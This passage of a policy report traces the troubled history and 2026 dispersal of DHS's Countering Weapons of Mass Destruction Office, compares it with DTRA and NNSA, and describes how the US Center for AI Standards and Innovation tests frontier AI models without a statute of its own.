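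BioWatch had a longer record of trouble. Its samplers draw air through filters, which staff collect by hand and take to public health laboratories for analysis, so an attack would have exposed people well before anyone saw a result. DHS tried to replace the samplers with automated detectors in a project called Generation-3, but cancelled it in 2014, two years after GAO advised the department to reconsider whether it needed the system.

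The CWMD Office tried again with a programme named Biological Detection for the 21st Century. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), auditors found in 2021 that DHS had not followed good practice in assessing whether the technology was ready, and had not done the assessments before important purchasing decisions. DHS rewrote its guidance in response, but by March 2024 it still had not shown that it was doing the assessments in time. The old network was still in use in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025, according to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, which calls it the nation's only civilian system able to give early warning of a biological attack.

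The BioWatch problem predates the merger, so it is weak evidence against consolidation, but it does show that moving a failing programme into a new office does not fix it. The office had to replace BioWatch's technology after an earlier attempt had failed, and it repeated some of the same mistakes about whether the replacement was ready.

Coordination improved in chemical defence, where a merger should help most. In 2018, GAO found that DHS had not fully integrated its chemical programmes. The office issued a strategy in December 2019, and an implementation plan covering several DHS agencies followed in September 2021. The two documents took three years to produce, but the department had previously lacked a common plan.

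State and local officials in GAO discussion groups were also generally satisfied with the office's training and its help in acquiring equipment, though they wanted more regular communication. The groups included police, fire and health officials from 15 places in the office's programmes. The sample was small and GAO warned against generalising from it, but the participants used the office's services.

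GAO made 18 recommendations about this work between 2018 and March 2024, including five in March 2024. By then, DHS had fully carried out nine of the earlier 13 and partly carried out one. GAO also found that, more than five years after Congress had asked for performance measures for Securing the Cities, the office still had not clearly told its partners what performance it expected from them.

### Staff morale and the departure of the health staff

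The CWMD Office ranked last among more than 400 units in the 2019 ranking of the best places to work in the federal government. It ranked 403rd of 411 in 2020, according to GAO, and 430th of 432 in 2022, with an engagement score of 39.4, according to Federal News Network.

Airport screening and border duty may help to explain DHS's poor scores overall, but they don't explain the office's, because its staff were nuclear physicists, biological engineers and veterinarians. The office held listening sessions to find the causes, and FEDweek reports that staff named the predecessor offices' different cultures as one of them. GAO also noted problems with leadership, communication and a shared sense of mission. Some survey answers improved between 2019 and 2020, but the office stayed near the bottom of the list.

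In 2022 DHS partly reversed the merger by creating an Office of Health Security and moving the chief medical officer and other health staff there. According to FEDagent's *DHS Launches New Health Security Office*, the department said the change would address concerns about the CWMD Office. BioWatch and the biosurveillance centre stayed in the CWMD Office, so the people who would detect a biological attack were again in a different office from the department's senior doctors.

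Congress had not amended the 2018 act to match, so the statute still placed the chief medical officer inside the CWMD Office, reporting to its assistant secretary.

### An early report on AI and weapons

The office also led one of the government's first studies of AI and weapons of mass destruction. In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Joe Biden told the secretary of homeland security to examine how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. The secretary had 180 days and had to consult the Energy Department, the White House science office and outside experts, including AI developers. In the report, published in 2024, DHS warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill.

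The office was a sensible choice, since it already employed specialists in all four kinds of weapon. But the assignment came from an executive order and covered a single report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no statute required the office to update its findings. The list of functions that Congress moved in 2026 does not include AI. If DHS repeated the study, the small policy staff that took over weapons risk assessment would be the natural choice to do it.

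### The missed renewal of 2023

Legislators use sunset clauses to force themselves to review an office before they keep it. In this case the review took place and almost everyone involved favoured renewal, but the office still lost its long-term authorisation.

By October 2023 bills to keep the office had cleared the homeland security committees of both chambers with little resistance. Neither had reached a floor vote, and the House could not pass anything because it had no speaker. On 11 December the House voted 394 to 0 to extend the office for seven years. The bill, U.S. Congress' *HR 3224* (2023), also required a plan to improve morale, so its drafters had looked at the office's record.

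That left ten days for the Senate, where a bill can pass quickly by unanimous consent unless a senator objects. Coyle (2023), who writes about security legislation, noted that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had voted in committee against a Senate bill to extend the office and substantially rewrite its statute, and expected him to object to the House bill as well. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* later confirmed that Paul had held up the renewal through small procedural manoeuvres. The Senate could have overcome his objection by giving the bill floor time, so the outcome also depended on its leaders' priorities.

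The harm began well before the deadline. In October 2023 Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary from 2023 to 2025, told reporters that contractors were already leaving for more secure projects. The department told its agencies to leave vacant any job that a CWMD employee could fill, and hoped to offer each employee three other jobs at the same grade. Callahan said it would be the largest reassignment that DHS management had ever directed. It would also have been hard to reverse, because employees who had moved would have had to compete for their old jobs if Congress then renewed the office.

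Callahan testified that 24 of about 240 employees left between October 2023 and February 2024, according to Federal News Network. Some may have left anyway because of poor morale, but Callahan said the threat of termination had caused a great deal of uncertainty.

The office survived because Congress extended it in temporary and annual spending laws, but each extension expired with the law that contained it. According to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Shutdown Impacts (2026)*, a briefing from February 2026, the office therefore had no legal authority to exist whenever DHS funding lapsed. Other parts of the department could keep essential staff at work without pay. The briefing warned that a long lapse would interrupt the detection of biological agents and the screening of the department's mail, and that restarting the work would add delay and cost.

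Under a sunset clause written this way, an office closes if Congress does nothing. The House's unanimous vote could not save the office because the office's opponents needed only to delay. Congress could instead have required a vote to end the office, or given it an automatic extra year while a renewal bill was pending. Either version would have weakened the pressure to review the office but spared it two years of short extensions.

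The expired authorisation also left the office vulnerable to closure. In 2025 Trump's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), nearly closed it. Talking Points Memo called the office a target of opportunity because it had been created by a merger and its renewal was unfinished. By then Paul chaired the Senate committee that would have had to approve a new authorisation.

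### How Congress dispersed the office

In May 2025, Trump's budget request to Congress for fiscal year 2026 proposed eliminating the office and spreading its functions across DHS. The House Appropriations Committee endorsed the idea, according to Painter's analysis for Congress, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The proposal became law on 30 April 2026 as part of the department's annual spending act, *Public Law 119–86* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

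Section 513 of the act makes an exception to the usual bar on using section 872, letting the secretary move the functions of the CWMD Office and its assistant secretary if the moves match a table in the act's explanatory statement. Such statements normally guide an agency without having the force of statute, but Congress made this one binding on where the functions could go by tying the exception to the table. The secretary could not, for instance, give BioWatch to CISA without asking Congress again.

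The table is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. Its entries add up to $374.9 million.

| New home in DHS | Money, fiscal 2026 | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | $216.7 million | Biological Support Program, which covers BioWatch ($83.7m); operational and mission support ($79.0m); Securing the Cities ($34.5m); training and exercises ($19.6m) |
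| Office of the Secretary | $57.2 million | Risk assessment and detection architecture ($33.2m); National Biosurveillance Integration Center ($24.0m) |
| Science and Technology Directorate | $54.4 million | Long-range research ($26.5m); development of detectors ($21.5m); technical forensics ($2.0m); research support ($4.4m) |
| CBP | $42.1 million | Portal monitors and their replacements ($34.4m); support for the monitors ($4.4m); international rail programme ($1.3m); handheld and portable detectors ($2.0m) |
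| Coast Guard | $2.0 million | Handheld and portable detectors |
| Transportation Security Administration | $1.3 million | Portable detectors |
| Secret Service | $1.3 million | Portable detectors |

FEMA received 58% of the money, much more than CBP, although the border equipment was the most visible part of the office's work. The table allocates functions and dollars to each destination but does not set staff numbers. Some employees moved with their programmes. For example, Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the training manager's group went to FEMA.

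In the explanatory statement, Congress also directed the DHS secretary to replace the assistant secretary with a department-wide coordinator for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The coordinator is a senior civil servant whose post is funded from the risk assessment money in the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans. The secretary also had 90 days, until 29 July 2026, to brief the appropriations committees on plans to prevent any degradation of the office's former functions.

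The coordinator can convene the DHS agencies, assess risks and advise on where detectors should go, but the explanatory statement gives the post no authority to direct another agency's staff or approve its purchases. Coyle argues that losing an assistant secretary will significantly reduce this work's influence within the department. He is probably right, but rank is only part of the reason, since the assistant secretary could not command CBP or FEMA either. The bigger difference is that the assistant secretary controlled about $400 million in programmes and hundreds of people, whereas the coordinator works within a policy office that receives $33.2 million of the transferred money.

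The post is also less secure because it rests on a direction in one year's explanatory statement. A secretary who lost interest in it could end it without asking Congress to amend a statute.

### Whether the statute still stands

The statute that established the office, section 591 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, appears to remain on the books although the office no longer exists. Section 513 of the 2026 act moved the office's functions elsewhere but did not repeal section 591. Coyle, writing three weeks after the act became law, said that Congress still needed to rewrite the section to match the reorganisation. An online copy of the U.S. Code from August 2026 still included it.

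The office can expire without Congress repealing the section, because the section contains the sunset clause. The official code still showed the original five-year limit after 2023, which is consistent with Congress having postponed the end date through spending laws without changing the text. If the February 2026 briefing was right about the law, the office terminated when DHS funding lapsed that month, before the April act distributed its work.

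There is some room for doubt, because Section 513 refers to the functions of the assistant secretary as though that official still had them. The table of transfers dates from January, before the lapse, so the wording may reflect the earlier situation. A court is unlikely to have to decide the point, since nobody is trying to run the office.

The status of the programmes matters more. Securing the Cities has its own section of the code, which requires the secretary to run it "through the Assistant Secretary". The law on the biosurveillance centre uses similar language. The sunset clause ends the office but does not mention these programmes, so the secretary probably must still run them, now through other officials. But the 2023 House bill stated that the sunset would not apply to the chief medical officer or to the department's programme of medical countermeasures, evidently to guard against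 the risk that duties placed inside the office would expire with it.

### Whether to keep the experts together

Callahan defended the office before and after she left it. In *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, she asked readers to imagine a swarm of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium, and argued that the office was the part of the federal government best equipped to prevent it. Such an attack would involve chemists, event security, detection equipment, local police and hospitals, and a single office could send a team that already knew how these worked together. In 2025 the office carried out 1,020 operations, exercises and other events in 48 states and territories, including 132 deployments of its mobile detection teams.

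She also pointed to the office's purchasing. In 2023 the office had 56,000 personal radiation detectors in use, 40,000 with DHS and 16,000 with state and local agencies. It bought them in bulk, which brought down the price, and sent experts to teach officers how to use them. Los Angeles and New York City lobbied Congress to save the office because they relied on it to plan for large events.

Those activity figures come from the department and its former official, and they measure effort, not whether the office would have stopped an attack. That is hard to measure for any body whose job is prevention. The cities' support is better evidence, although they received free equipment and training and had an interest in keeping it.

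The case for dispersal is that the people who use a tool should choose it. CBP's officers operate the portal monitors and deal with the queues caused by false alarms. For years a different office bought the monitors, and by 2022 the replacements were late and CBP was disappointed with the test results. Now that CBP controls the budget, it can decide what it needs and is responsible for the results. Coyle worries about the loss of influence but agrees that this transfer makes sense. He also supports moving the training to FEMA, which already runs much of the department's training and might do it more cheaply.

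The argument is strongest for large fixed equipment that one agency uses. Even there it has a weakness, because CBP also has to keep trade moving and might accept a monitor that misses more if it raises fewer alarms. Someone outside CBP needs to check that trade-off, and in the new arrangement the coordinator would have to do it without controlling the money.

Portable detectors are a worse fit. Congress gave CBP, the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service $1.29 million each for portable equipment, so four agencies now have small budgets for similar devices. They could still buy jointly if somebody organised it.

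How well FEMA handles its share of the office's work will depend on its capacity. The Congressional Research Service reports that FEMA's staff in 2026 was at its lowest level since 2020, and that the 2027 budget request would fund its fewest permanent positions in a decade. BioWatch and Securing the Cities may do well in an agency with close ties to local emergency services. They may also be neglected whenever FEMA is responding to a hurricane, as the Coast Guard's environmental work was when port security became urgent.

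The drawbacks of dispersal are clearest in biological detection. FEMA now pays for the air samplers, the secretary's office runs the centre that combines disease data, and the Science and Technology Directorate develops new detectors. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that the directorate plans to expand and wants new testing sites, partnerships with industry and staff to lead the work. If the directorate develops a good replacement for BioWatch, it will have to persuade FEMA to adopt it, much as the nuclear office once had to satisfy CBP.

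Trump's budget request for 2027, sent to Congress in early April 2026 before the dispersal became law, would reunite much of this work in a new office inside CISA. That office would hold the former office's strategy, risk assessment, intelligence analysis, biosurveillance centre, operational programmes, grants, research and testing. CBP would buy the large radiation detectors, and each agency would buy its own portable ones. If Congress agreed, most of the programmes would move for the second time in about a year.

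## The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency

Two larger agencies that counter weapons of mass destruction have outlasted the CWMD Office. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) has been the Pentagon's centre of expertise on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since October 1998. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has run the US nuclear weapons laboratories and factories since March 2000. Both were still operating in August 2026, when NNSA (2026) reported that they had jointly removed a dangerous radioactive source from a facility in Guatemala.

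| | DTRA | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Order of the defense secretary, under a general law on defence agencies | Establishing statute, within the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 |
| Head | Director chosen by the Defense Department's leaders | Administrator, who is also a Senate-confirmed under secretary of energy |
| Money | $1.9 billion in its first year, from the defence budget | Separate request within the Energy Department's budget |
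| Powers | Advises, equips and inspects for the military, without commanding it | Directs its laboratories and factories, which contractors operate |
| Moved in | Three Pentagon bodies and two programme offices | Six parts of the Energy Department |

### How the Pentagon assembled DTRA

William Cohen became defense secretary in January 1997, two years after a religious sect killed twelve people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. He asked his deputy, John Hamre, to review the department's work on weapons of mass destruction. The agency's official history, *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002), recounts that Hamre found the work had no institutional centre. He also thought that nuclear expertise was fading because the armed services had stopped sending their best people to the agency that then held it.

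Hamre and the department's acquisition chief, Jacques Gansler, chose five bodies to merge:

- The Defense Special Weapons Agency studied the effects of nuclear weapons and helped to keep track of the stockpile.
- The On-Site Inspection Agency carried out inspections under arms control treaties and escorted foreign inspectors at US sites.
- The Defense Technology Security Administration reviewed export licences for military and dual-use goods.
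- The Cooperative Threat Reduction office helped former Soviet states to destroy or secure their weapons.
- A small office managed chemical and biological defence programmes.

Cohen announced the merger in November 1997 and opened DTRA on 1 October 1998. A general law lets the defense secretary set up agencies that serve the whole department, so he did not need a new act of Congress. DTRA's later charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA)* (2013), cites that law.

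Specialists in nuclear weapons objected during the planning that their agency would lose its independence, and congressional staff did not want the former Soviet programme submerged in a larger body. Hamre later admitted two mistakes. He had announced the new agency as part of a cost-cutting drive, alongside a forecast that merging agencies could reduce their staff by 21%, so employees assumed that he meant to cut jobs. Myers (1998) reported in *Pentagon Launches New Nuke Agency*, on the day DTRA opened, that the merger looked unlikely to eliminate any. Hamre's other mistake was trying to abolish the Senate-confirmed post that had overseen several of the programmes. Congressional staff blocked him, and he left the post vacant.

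From February 1998, the heads of all five bodies met weekly to settle the details. The people who would run the merged agency therefore designed much of it, unlike at DHS.

DTRA began with 2,110 staff, and for many of them the work changed little. The treaty inspectors became a directorate of 763 people with the same duties. Another 59 people ran the former Soviet programme, for which Congress appropriated $440 million that year. In 2000 the deputy director, Robert Bongiovi, concluded that DTRA had a single mission but still operated as several organisations. He and the director regrouped the work around four missions, including direct support to military commands. They also moved the headquarters from Dulles airport to Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, partly to bring scattered staff together. The merger had almost a year of preparation, but it took at least two more years to change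 how the agency worked.

### Civilian officials and military commanders

Under the 2013 charter, DTRA's director reported to the under secretary of defense for acquisition, a civilian. The reporting line originally ran through the Pentagon's director of research, but by 2005 the agency's charter had put DTRA under the assistant for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, a post Hamre had tried to abolish.

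DTRA is also a combat support agency, which lets it directly support the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the combatant commanders, who run military operations in a region or a field such as special operations (Army Chemical Review, 2013). DTRA gives them technology, remote advice and experts who can travel to them.

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, DTRA sent targeting teams to Pentagon command centres and to the US European Command in Germany. The teams used the agency's software to show planners how best to strike a target and what the strike might do to nearby civilians. Commanders could use the software without owning it or employing its developers, and the civilian officials who oversaw DTRA's research did not have to choose the targets.

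Both lines of authority led to DTRA's director. In 2005, according to CBRNE Central's *Strategic Command Center for Combating WMD (SCC-WMD)*, the military set up a planning centre at DTRA's site in Fort Belvoir. The centre belonged to Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces. Under the 2013 charter, DTRA's director also headed this centre, and the commander of Strategic Command could assign it tasks directly. Such an arrangement can give one official conflicting instructions, but it also put the military planners and the scientists they needed under the same head.

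### How duties moved in and out of DTRA

DTRA lost export licensing within three years. On 31 August 2001 the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, signed a memorandum that re-created the Defense Technology Security Administration under the department's policy chief. Key members of Congress supported the move. DTRA was supposed to keep its reviews of critical military technologies and its monitoring of foreign launches of US satellites, but officials had not settled the division of staff and duties by the end of the year. Licensing depends heavily on policy judgements about other countries, which may be why it fitted poorly in a technical agency.

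The Pentagon's budget office also considered moving the former Soviet programme to another department that summer, but the programme stayed. DTRA took on other work over time, and by 2015 its charter had made it responsible for the technical centre that predicts how toxic or radioactive material will spread after a release, a service it provides to DHS and local responders.

DTRA's charter is an internal directive, so the department's leaders could make such changes without a vote in Congress. That made it easy to correct a poor fit, but it also meant the agency could lose a whole directorate through one memorandum.

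In the most prominent later transfer, the military's lead role in countering weapons of mass destruction moved to Special Operations Command from Strategic Command, which had held it instead of DTRA. President Barack Obama ordered the change in August 2016, and it took effect in January 2017. Defense One (2017) reported that Strategic Command lost the role amid criticism that it had given the work too little attention and investment. It also questioned the choice of Special Operations Command, because special forces had long experience of tracking nuclear weapons and making them safe but less of preventing countries from acquiring them or of responding to a disaster, and were already busy with a worldwide counterterrorism campaign.

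The new lead was a coordinator with clear limits on its authority. The deputy commander of Special Operations Command told the Senate that Strategic Command kept nuclear operations, two regional commands kept the response to attacks at home, and the Joint Staff managed the development of new equipment (Osterman, 2018, *Statement of Lieutenant General Joseph L. Osterman, U.S. Marine Corps*). He also said that the transfer had exposed gaps. A first review found that the regional commands lacked the capacity to counter these weapons, perhaps mainly because nobody had given them clear tasks. They also tended to regard prevention as a job for civilian agencies.

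Strategic Command had held the lead for years, with expert planners next door to DTRA, but the regional commands were still not ready. Good advice and central planning had apparently not been enough to make them treat the work as their own. When Special Operations Command took over the lead, it put part of its new planning centre beside DTRA at Fort Belvoir, and the agency did not have to move or break up.

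### How NNSA's semi-autonomy works

Congress designed NNSA in much more detail. After security failures at the nuclear weapons laboratories, it established the agency through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2024), which sets out the statute as amended, describes NNSA as a "separately organized agency" within the department. NNSA took in the department's offices for defence programmes, nonproliferation, surplus nuclear material and naval reactors, along with the weapons factories and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

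The basic principle of semi-autonomy is that the energy secretary controls NNSA but the rest of the Energy Department does not.

With the Senate's consent, the president appoints an under secretary for nuclear security, who automatically becomes NNSA's administrator. By statute, the appointee must have a background in national security, management and relevant technical fields. The administrator answers to the energy secretary, who may delegate this control only to the deputy secretary, so no assistant secretary or department-wide manager can supervise the administrator.

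NNSA's staff answer to the administrator, and the energy secretary must direct them through the administrator. Other Energy Department officials cannot give orders to NNSA's staff or to the contractors' employees who run its laboratories and factories, though the secretary keeps authority over those employees. NNSA has its own general counsel and staff for personnel, relations with Congress and public affairs, so it does not depend on the department's central offices for this work.

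In October 2000, seven months after NNSA began work, Congress strengthened NNSA's separation from the rest of the department. It barred almost everyone from holding posts in both. It also stopped the secretary from creating, changing or closing any part of NNSA or moving its functions. The secretary may still add functions to NNSA after consulting the administrator and Congress, and may move environmental clean-up work out of it. This is much stronger protection than the CWMD Office had, because it covers NNSA's work as well as its existence.

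Finally, the president's budget must list NNSA's funding request separately from the rest of the Energy Department's. The administrator prepares NNSA's budget and sends Congress a spending plan for at least five years. The secretary cannot hide a cut to the laboratories in a department-wide total, but NNSA's request is still part of the department's.

If the department's safety experts think a building at Los Alamos is dangerous, they can't order the laboratory to close it. The secretary can ask them to review the building and, if their findings are convincing, tell the administrator to act. The administrator then directs the contractor. The formal chain of command is clear, but the secretary remains responsible for policy and for ensuring that NNSA obeys safety law, and so needs staff outside NNSA to check its work. As a result, two groups of officials may examine the same decision.

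In 2006 Congress abolished NNSA's own counterintelligence office, whose function was closely related to the original security failures, and put the intelligence and counterintelligence staff under the secretary's direct control. That arrangement was due to end in 2010, but Congress made it permanent in 2009.

NNSA has no general power over other agencies, but they can draw on its expertise. The statute requires the secretary to set up procedures for other agencies to use the weapons laboratories, including for defence against weapons of mass destruction. An AI office in another department could therefore use the laboratories' knowledge without taking them over. If Congress instead put AI oversight in the Energy Department, as some lawmakers have suggested, it would have to decide whether the new office should sit inside or outside NNSA's protected boundary.

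### The Augustine–Mies findings

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013, Congress ordered a review of how the government managed its nuclear weapons work. The co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led Strategic Command.

Augustine and Mies gave a House subcommittee their interim findings on 26 March 2014. AIP's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014) reports Augustine's testimony that the "experiment" of a semi-autonomous NNSA had failed "as implemented". Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) quotes him as adding that the structure had not produced the effective system Congress intended. Schneider and Jacobson's *Governance Panel to Congress* (2014) reports that Mies called the governance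 model "fundamentally flawed". Mies's wording suggests that the design itself was at fault, while Augustine's leaves open whether better managers could have made it work.

Their most concrete evidence was that NNSA had failed to deliver weapons and essential nuclear facilities on schedule and on budget, as POGO's *Congress Slams Nuclear Agency for Recent Failures* reports. The panel attributed part of the trouble to overlapping headquarters staffs in NNSA and the wider department, which made it unclear who was accountable. The statute barred outside officials from giving NNSA's staff orders, but they could still review the work or slow it down.

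The criticism did not extend to the weapons themselves. Augustine and Mies, the panel's co-chairs, told the Senate in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2014) that the current viability of the nuclear deterrent was not in question. In *Perspective* (2014), based on remarks to the panel, Harvey likewise judged that NNSA's scientific work to certify the stockpile's safety and reliability was going well. Frank Klotz, NNSA's new administrator, "categorically" rejected the interim findings, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New NNSA Admin. Disagrees With Suggestion That Agency is 'Failed Experiment'* (2014). He was defending his own agency, but he and the panel could both have been partly right, since a laboratory can do excellent science while its construction projects run years late.

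The final report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, appeared in late 2014. According to the National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report*, it made 19 recommendations and found that the existing structures and many practices were "inefficient and ineffective". The panel considered giving NNSA more autonomy or moving it to the Defense Department. It preferred to return NNSA fully to the Energy Department, according to a trade journal's account reposted on the blog LLNL The True Story (2014). The panel thought a knowledgeable cabinet secretary needed to be in charge of the work. It also proposed adding nuclear security to the Energy Department's name, so that future presidents would choose secretaries with that job in mind.

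Congress did not adopt the main recommendation, and NNSA's semi-autonomous status was still in the statute a decade later. Congress tried to improve management within the existing structure. In 2015 it barred bonuses for a year for employees whose mismanagement had caused serious cost overruns or delays on a project. It also required NNSA to explain to Congress whether to end the contracts of companies responsible for similar failures. The fiscal 2020 defence act made NNSA's head of cost estimating report directly to the administrator.

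Congress also gave NNSA more freedom to hire. The fiscal 2013 act raised the number of technical and management posts NNSA could fill under special appointment and pay rules from 300 to 600, and the limit reached 1,200 by fiscal 2024. These rules matter for any office that competes with private companies for scientists, and NNSA got them while remaining part of the Energy Department.

In 2016 Congress asked for another panel to follow the reforms. *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017) was the panel's first report, produced by the National Academies with the National Academy of Public Administration. A later National Academies report acknowledged that NNSA had taken a number of steps to address the earlier criticism, but one of its chapters is titled "Progress, but Continuing Concerns". NNSA had therefore improved without the reorganisation that Augustine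 and Mies wanted. This weakens the claim that semi-autonomy made reform impossible, though it does not show that the structure was good.

### Why both agencies lasted

Their size made both agencies harder to close than the CWMD Office. DTRA started with about nine times as many government employees as the CWMD Office had in 2023, and nearly five times its annual budget. NNSA was far larger than DTRA. Harahan and Bennett note that in 2001 a single directorate at Los Alamos had more than 3,000 people and an annual budget of $1 billion. Few organisations could take over a plutonium laboratory, whereas Congress could distribute the CWMD Office's programmes among seven parts of DHS.

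NNSA's statute also has no sunset clause for the agency, and Congress can amend it through the annual defence authorisation act. Of the 24 acts from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2024, 20 changed the statute. NNSA's supporters and critics could respond to a problem by adding a clause to a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway, whereas the CWMD Office depended on its own renewal bill.

DTRA has lasted without an establishing statute of its own, so permanent legislation cannot be the whole explanation for an agency's survival. It had defence funding and military commands that used its work. In June 2026 its acting director, Major General Lyle Drew, was still justifying that work by its military use. DVIDS's *DTRA Acting Director Challenges University Researchers to Architect the Future* reports that he credited laboratory research of the kind the agency funds with helping a 30,000-pound bomb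 penetrate solid rock before it exploded.

NNSA's main customers depend on it even more. The armed forces need its warheads and the Navy needs its reactors, and neither can buy them elsewhere. Of the CWMD Office's customers, CBP could manage without it, and city police forces had much less influence in Congress than the Pentagon.

An agency can survive poor performance if another part of government depends on its work. Augustine and Mies called NNSA's governance a failure, but they wanted to move the agency rather than abolish its work. An AI testing office would be in a weaker position if its main product were advice that companies and other agencies could ignore. It would be safer if another part of government needed its results to make a required decision, such as whether to use a model on military networks.

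## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023 to 2026: an office without its own statute

The Commerce Department set up CAISI in 2023 without an act of Congress, and officials have since changed its name, mission, director, publications and reporting line without a vote in Congress. No company or agency has to act on its test results.

### An institute inside a standards bureau

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave NIST, the government's measurement and standards bureau, a list of AI safety tasks but did not create a new institute. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within days and announced it that November at a summit in Britain. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki article, names Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director.

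The institute's legal basis was therefore the Commerce Department's decision about how to organise NIST, a bureau that had existed since 1901. Congress had already given NIST AI duties in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers measurement, voluntary standards and a framework for managing AI risks. An older law lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with outside partners. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists congressional mandates, executive orders, federal policies and industry needs as the drivers of the agency's AI work, and includes CAISI as one of several activities.

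These laws allow NIST to test a model if the developer agrees, but they do not require developers to agree or the Commerce Department to keep a separate testing centre.

This loose basis may have helped the institute survive a change of president. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) recounts that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but NIST's own powers did not change, so the institute could continue. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that officials had used "censorship and regulations" "under the guise of national security".

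The stated mission changed more than the daily work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading the use of AI in the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Preventing mass casualties is not one of the five, although the centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was drafting a bill to make the centre permanent, said in January 2026 that it had kept many functions under both administrations. According to MeriTalk, he added that it was unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency.

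The testing agreements continued. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directions. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes without having authority over its members.

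### Ten million dollars and a loan

CAISI has $15 million for 2026, made up of its $10 million annual appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' computing projects.

Two published comparisons with the UK AI Security Institute seem to conflict. In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference comes from the American figure:

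| Comparison | US figure | Multiple | UK budget it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $15 million, with the loan | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |
| Associated Press | $10 million, without the loan | About 8 | About $80 million |

A British budget of $85 million would fit both comparisons, since it is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million. Transformer's figure is the better guide to what CAISI could spend in 2026. But the loan runs out after two years and CAISI may have to repay it from later budgets, so the Associated Press figure better reflects the funding it can count on.

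The appropriation also seems to have stayed the same, even though the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five. EA Crux Project puts the institute's first budget at $10 million as well.

### A director for four days

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that he supported a statute for CAISI. He also said the centre should concentrate on what NIST does well, which in his view was writing standards. He did not emphasise testing models for dangerous abilities.

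In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House asked him to resign four days into the job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that some officials attribute the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a risk to its supply chain.

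Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. At about the same time, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI jointly with him, according to a Commerce official whose account became public in October.

In May the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, though the testing it described continued. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message six days after the department published it. Officials gave no explanation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the White House had told CAISI to take the page down while the president's staff finished an executive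 order on the same subject.

### The June order on early access to models

Trump planned to sign that order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and some industry leaders. He said he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that officials had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Between the two dates, the maximum period of early government access fell from 90 days to 30.

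Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, sets out how the process should work:

1. The agencies write a classified test of cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision, but the director does not need a request to make it.
3. The developer may then give the government early access, before other trusted partners receive the model.
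4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

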